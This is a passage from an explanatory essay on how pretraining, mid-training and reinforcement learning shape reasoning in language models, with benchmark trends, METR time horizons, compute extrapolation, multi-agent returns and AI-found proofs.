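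The researchers also tested how little pretraining on a subject a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve harder problems in that subject. They pretrained models almost entirely on one kind of story, with problems of up to 20 operations, and added a small share of another kind, with problems of at most two operations. They then used both kinds equally in reinforcement learning, at every level of difficulty. The models learned to solve problems of the second kind with up to 20 operations when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but they did not learn to solve its harder problems when it made up 0.1% or was absent.

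One percent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. In another test, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer when the examples covered the full range of difficulty, even when reinforcement learning included no stories of the second kind.

A third experiment varied the number of hard problems in pretraining. More hard problems always gave a better final model, but reinforcement learning added most when they made up a moderate share. When 20% of the data came from the hardest pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It added less when pretraining covered that range more fully. This seems to conflict with the chess study, which found that more pretraining made reinforcement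 learning more productive, but the two experiments differed. The chess team added more games of the same kind and measured pass@1 on puzzles that remained difficult, whereas Zhang and colleagues taught the model more of the skills that reinforcement learning would otherwise have developed.

### A stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Many developers now add mid-training, in which a model still learns to predict text but reads material closer to what it will meet in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations and asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. They started from the usual estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning adds two to generate the token and two to compute its probability under a reference model. A token in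 reinforcement learning therefore takes ten operations per parameter, as much compute as 5/3 tokens in mid-training. This ratio doesn't account for the several answers the model writes for each problem.

Giving 20% of the budget to reinforcement learning produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while 80% was better on problems with 15 to 20. Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems. But with larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on them, so part of the benefit of mid-training is a faster start.

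The two stages also supply different information. Mid-training shows the model complete solutions to problems it could rarely solve, while reinforcement learning only grades the model's own attempts. A good result from mid-training is therefore evidence about the value of worked solutions as well as about the best use of compute.

More detailed feedback helped during reinforcement learning too. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as the correct answer, pass@1 on the hardest problems rose by 4 to 5%. They could check the steps because they had the graph for every problem. Most real questions come with nothing equivalent, so a developer would have to rely on another model to judge the steps.

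### What carries over to larger models

The chess team checked its law in language by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens of text, most of it mathematical. They took 14 versions from different points in pretraining, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens predicted a steeper slope, so the relationship between pretraining and later gains isn't limited to chess. But all 14 versions were the same size, and the team reported only pass@1, so this check doesn't test the effect of model size, the best division of compute or the flat pass@16.

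The chess numbers are unlikely to carry over to language models. In chess, ten times as much data cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by a factor of almost five, compared with about two in the earlier language experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues. Because extra data helps more in chess, the best division of compute must be different in language. The team also searched budgets only up to 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the largest training runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* presents its constants as a description of a controlled setting and makes no forecast for language models. The 1% threshold for arithmetic stories is just as specific to its setting, as the researchers' second test shows.

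The importance of problem difficulty has better support in larger models. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, adapted the arithmetic task for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. After reinforcement learning on only the hardest problems, at difficulty 15, the model reached 53% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. Training on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still produced 92% accuracy on the difficulty-15 problems. The researchers saw the same pattern with a Llama model. Training only on very simple problems failed.

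They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler network trained to follow a chain of links to its end. With enough short chains in the training data, the time needed to learn the method grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. If every chain is long, the network hardly changes even when training time grows exponentially with chain length. The proof assumes a single layer and a slight initial preference for moving in the right direction. The result supports the idea that easy problems can teach a method for hard ones, provided that the same method solves both.

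A model that has learned two skills separately may still be unable to combine them, even after reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. All three models learned both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Two of the three were Qwen models, and they still solved none after reinforcement learning. After training on 100 worked examples of combined problems, one of these Qwen models solved 6% in a single attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%.

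The third model, Google's Gemma 3, did improve without such examples, from zero to 48%. Qu looked for the reason and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, a test with 150 problems and 64 attempts at each would show no successes 64% of the time. Developers of large models can't look up what the pretraining contained, so they have to estimate a model's chances by sampling in the same way, and a test of this size could easily miss the rare successes that reinforcement learning needs.

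## What the strongest models show

Researchers cannot study the strongest commercial models as closely as those small ones, because developers publish many scores but very little about training. The scores kept rising through November 2026, but it is much less clear how much of the rise came from reasoning training.

### A broad index of capabilities

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets it compare models that took different tests. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows some of the models that set records:

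| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to record-setting models without reasoning training, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That line rises by 6 points a year. A second line, for record-setting reasoning models since September 2024, rises by 14 points a year.

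The second line ends with Claude Fable 5. Extending it to early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, gives a predicted score of about 165. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports an actual score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The forecast was good, but the test was easy to pass, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date ran from 162 to 171 and a model no better than Claude Fable 5 would also have scored within it.

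An earlier report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested whether the pace had changed. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared their forecasts with later results. For the index, METR's estimates of task length and a set of maths benchmarks, the best forecasts came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

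The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no change of pace. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task, but Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answer.

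### How long a task a model can finish

METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists these estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

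METR (2026) originally found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew by a factor of 3.3 per year. A forum post on its January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the newer pace at a factor of ten per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute, which is also Ord's reasoning.

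The recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its upper limit. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the others.

A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the step from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so METR's chart probably exaggerates what the first reasoning model added.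 The later growth, from 40 minutes to many hours, does not have this problem.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he also attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check the model's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

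METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) summarises the results: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

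### Unfamiliar games and office work

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of a game-like environment without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

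The standard setup deletes the model's reasoning after every move, while the adapted one lets the model keep it. Keeping it raised the same model's score by 37 points. Training presumably taught the model to use its earlier reasoning, but the size of the gain still depended on how the test was set up.

ARC Prize cautions that its environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. The same model did much worse on office work, so a near-perfect score on one benchmark is a poor guide to the score on another. Business Standard reports that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

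Newer models have kept improving at such work without taking longer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI had cut its token prices by only 20%, so most of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens. Longer thinking is therefore unlikely to explain these gains.

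### Why a rising series is not a scaling law

These series relate performance to date, whereas a scaling law relates it to compute. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers increased inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and began to produce models that write out their reasoning. They also changed pretraining, data and tools, and they rarely publish the amounts.

Comparing models built on the same base removes one of these changes. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, built on the same base model, the following month. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference equals almost half a year of progress at the recent pace. But R1 also writes much longer answers, so the difference reflects both reasoning training and extra inference compute.

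If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model, then OpenAI gained 21 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 without any new pretraining. Longer answers, better training problems and better algorithms would all have contributed to that gain. Pretraining also helped. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run and no reasoning training, scored 9 points above GPT-4o.

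These comparisons suggest that reasoning training and the longer answers it produces explain most of OpenAI's progress up to August 2025. Outsiders have no similar comparisons for the 2026 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together.

A study of Anthropic points to another cause. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own version of the index, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the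 speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.)

Outsiders can't check that 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. The evidence for the speed-up also comes partly from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. He considers that reading untenable once the unreleased models are included.

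If METR is right, scores can rise faster even if compute keeps growing at the same rate, because AI helps researchers find better methods. A forecast based on a 2025 training curve would then be too low. A curve like those Khatri and colleagues fitted could still be correct for its own recipe, even as the company switched to a better recipe every few months.

Rising inference bills are a poor measure of how much the gains depend on longer thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons bills can rise. A model may use more compute on the same task, or it may take on larger tasks that would also cost more to give to a person. If a model writes ten times as many tokens to finish a job that takes a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's has not changed. Only an increase in compute on the same task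 supports Ord's claim that gains come mostly from longer thinking.

### Thinking for longer than in training

A model may benefit from extra thinking only up to the lengths used in training. If a developer limited a model to 100,000 tokens per task during training, a million tokens might be no better than 100,000. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, uses the term "compute extrapolation" for the opposite case, in which performance keeps rising as compute per task increases beyond the amount used in training.

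A single very long training task shouldn't count for much, since a model learns little from one task. Tillman therefore sets the training limit, N, at the point where tasks larger than N account for at most 1% of training compute. This works better for large runs than for small ones. Suppose ordinary tasks take 10^17 FLOP and one takes 10^21. In a run of 10^23 FLOP, that one task makes up 1% of the compute, so it doesn't affect N. In any smaller run, it makes up more than 1% and determines N.

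He describes compute extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so it is an amount of compute, unlike the ceiling of a training curve. The slope, p, compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, and F is some larger amount of compute, then

performance at F = f(N) + p·[f(F) − f(N)]

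Suppose a model scores 50% at N, after gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in inference compute. At 10 times N, the trend predicts 60%. If the model scores 56%, p is 0.6. At 100 times N, the trend predicts 70%. If the model scores 58%, p is 0.4. If compute beyond that brings no further gain, the ceiling is 100.

Tillman believes that the first reasoning models, such as o1 and R1, gained nothing from reasoning for longer than they had in training. He thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in maths and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's results leave some doubt about his view of the early models, because R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length during training. The model may already have been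 able to use lengths it had not seen in training, or the higher limit may only have let it finish answers it would otherwise have had to cut short.

Outsiders can rarely measure compute extrapolation because developers don't publish how much compute their training tasks used. The most suggestive public case is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam reports, in a later essay on groups of AI agents, that about 10,000 agents worked at once during an 88-hour run. If all of them worked throughout, the run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. A single group of 16 training attempts on that scale would take 1,600 agent-years, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI had trained the model on many tasks this large.

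If compute extrapolation becomes common, developers could train on fairly short tasks and get gains on much longer ones. This would ease the training costs that concern Ord, though users would still pay for the extra inference. It would also be a form of generalisation, since training never rewarded success at those lengths. But a base model might do something similar with the same tools and budget, and Tillman's two numbers don't compare a model with its base.

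### Ten thousand agents

In the Navier–Stokes run, a group of 10,000 agents solved a hard problem, but one success doesn't show how much the group's size mattered. A group of 1,000 might also have been enough. Naam argues that extra agents help a model get through many problems quickly but do much less to help it solve harder ones.

Naam compares several ways output can grow with the number of agents. If output is proportional to the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many. If the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.5, it takes 32 times as many, and if it is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are weaker still in the long run, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount of output. Naam concludes that experiments with larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse.

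This is far below what some forecasts of rapid AI progress assume. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and one by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. He also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the relationship were a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1. But experiments also need GPUs, so a GPU shortage could have limited their number regardless of how much the agents contributed.

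The formula for pass@k gives one reason to expect diminishing returns from adding agents. Agents that work separately on the same problem only add more attempts. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 10,000 agents will almost always succeed, so adding more barely helps. If the chance is one in a billion, at least one of the 10,000 succeeds only 0.001% of the time. Agents that share their results can do better by dividing the problem into parts, provided that someone or something can find the right parts.

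Naam acknowledges that there are few experiments and that better ways of dividing the work could change his conclusion. The economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, is unsure how much the limits on groups matter while individual models are improving so quickly. A better model raises the chance of success on each attempt, which can help far more on a very hard problem than adding agents.

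### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for generations, and other open problems as well. An OpenAI model and Claude Mythos each solved a longstanding problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Rodriguez mentions another problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years.

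Proofs like these avoid the main weakness of benchmarks as evidence of new abilities, which is that a model may have seen the questions in pretraining. A model cannot have memorised a proof that did not yet exist. It may well have read about every technique in the proof, but human mathematicians also build on known techniques, and their proofs still count as new.

A new proof is compatible with both views of reasoning training. The base model may already have had some chance of finding the proof within the same budget, or training may have made it possible to find. The result may also have depended on the people who set up the run, the tools the model used and the amount of inference compute.

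For a problem like this, one success is enough, because mathematicians or a proof-checking program can recognise a correct proof among thousands of failures. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k at a very large k, where Yue and colleagues found that small base models did as well as trained ones or better. If that held for the strongest models too, a developer with thousands of agents would gain little from using a trained model. That seems unlikely, since a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, use tools or continue another agent's work. But light fine-tuning might supply those skills, so their absence doesn't settle whether the base model already had the mathematical ability.

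The direct test would be to give the base model the same light fine-tuning, tools and budget, and see whether it finds the proof. No developer appears to have published such a test for the models that solved these problems or for those that set the records on the benchmarks above. Outsiders can't run it because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models. For a run as large as the one on Navier–Stokes, a single failure by the base model would prove little, and repeating the run would be very expensive.

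Developers also publicise the problems their models solve much more than the ones they don't. The proofs therefore show that success is possible, but they don't provide a success rate for comparing models.

### One success and repeated success

Results from several attempts can show more about which tasks a model is able to solve at all than a single-attempt score, and OpenAI published a few for GPT-6 Astra. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, the model solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports 55.9% and 68.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

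If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so it must have had little or no chance on many of the others. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of those within four attempts, so it improved on more than consistency at tasks the older model could already do. Four attempts are few, though, and the older model might catch up over hundreds. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a separate finished model, not GPT-6 Astra's base, so the gain could have come from any stage of training.

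Other tests measure whether a model succeeds every time, which a single-attempt score doesn't show. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same 3% of questions, so it still scores 97% when all five of five tries must be correct. The second has a 3% chance of failing on each try at any question, so its score falls to about 86%. A company could learn to keep the first model away from the questions it fails, but the second model may fail on a question it has answered correctly many times.

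According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. Its average single-attempt score could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the others, to about 91%, if it had the same chance of success on every question.

The closer the true figure is to 91%, the more the model could still gain from becoming more reliable, which is what supporters of the reliability view expect reasoning training to achieve.
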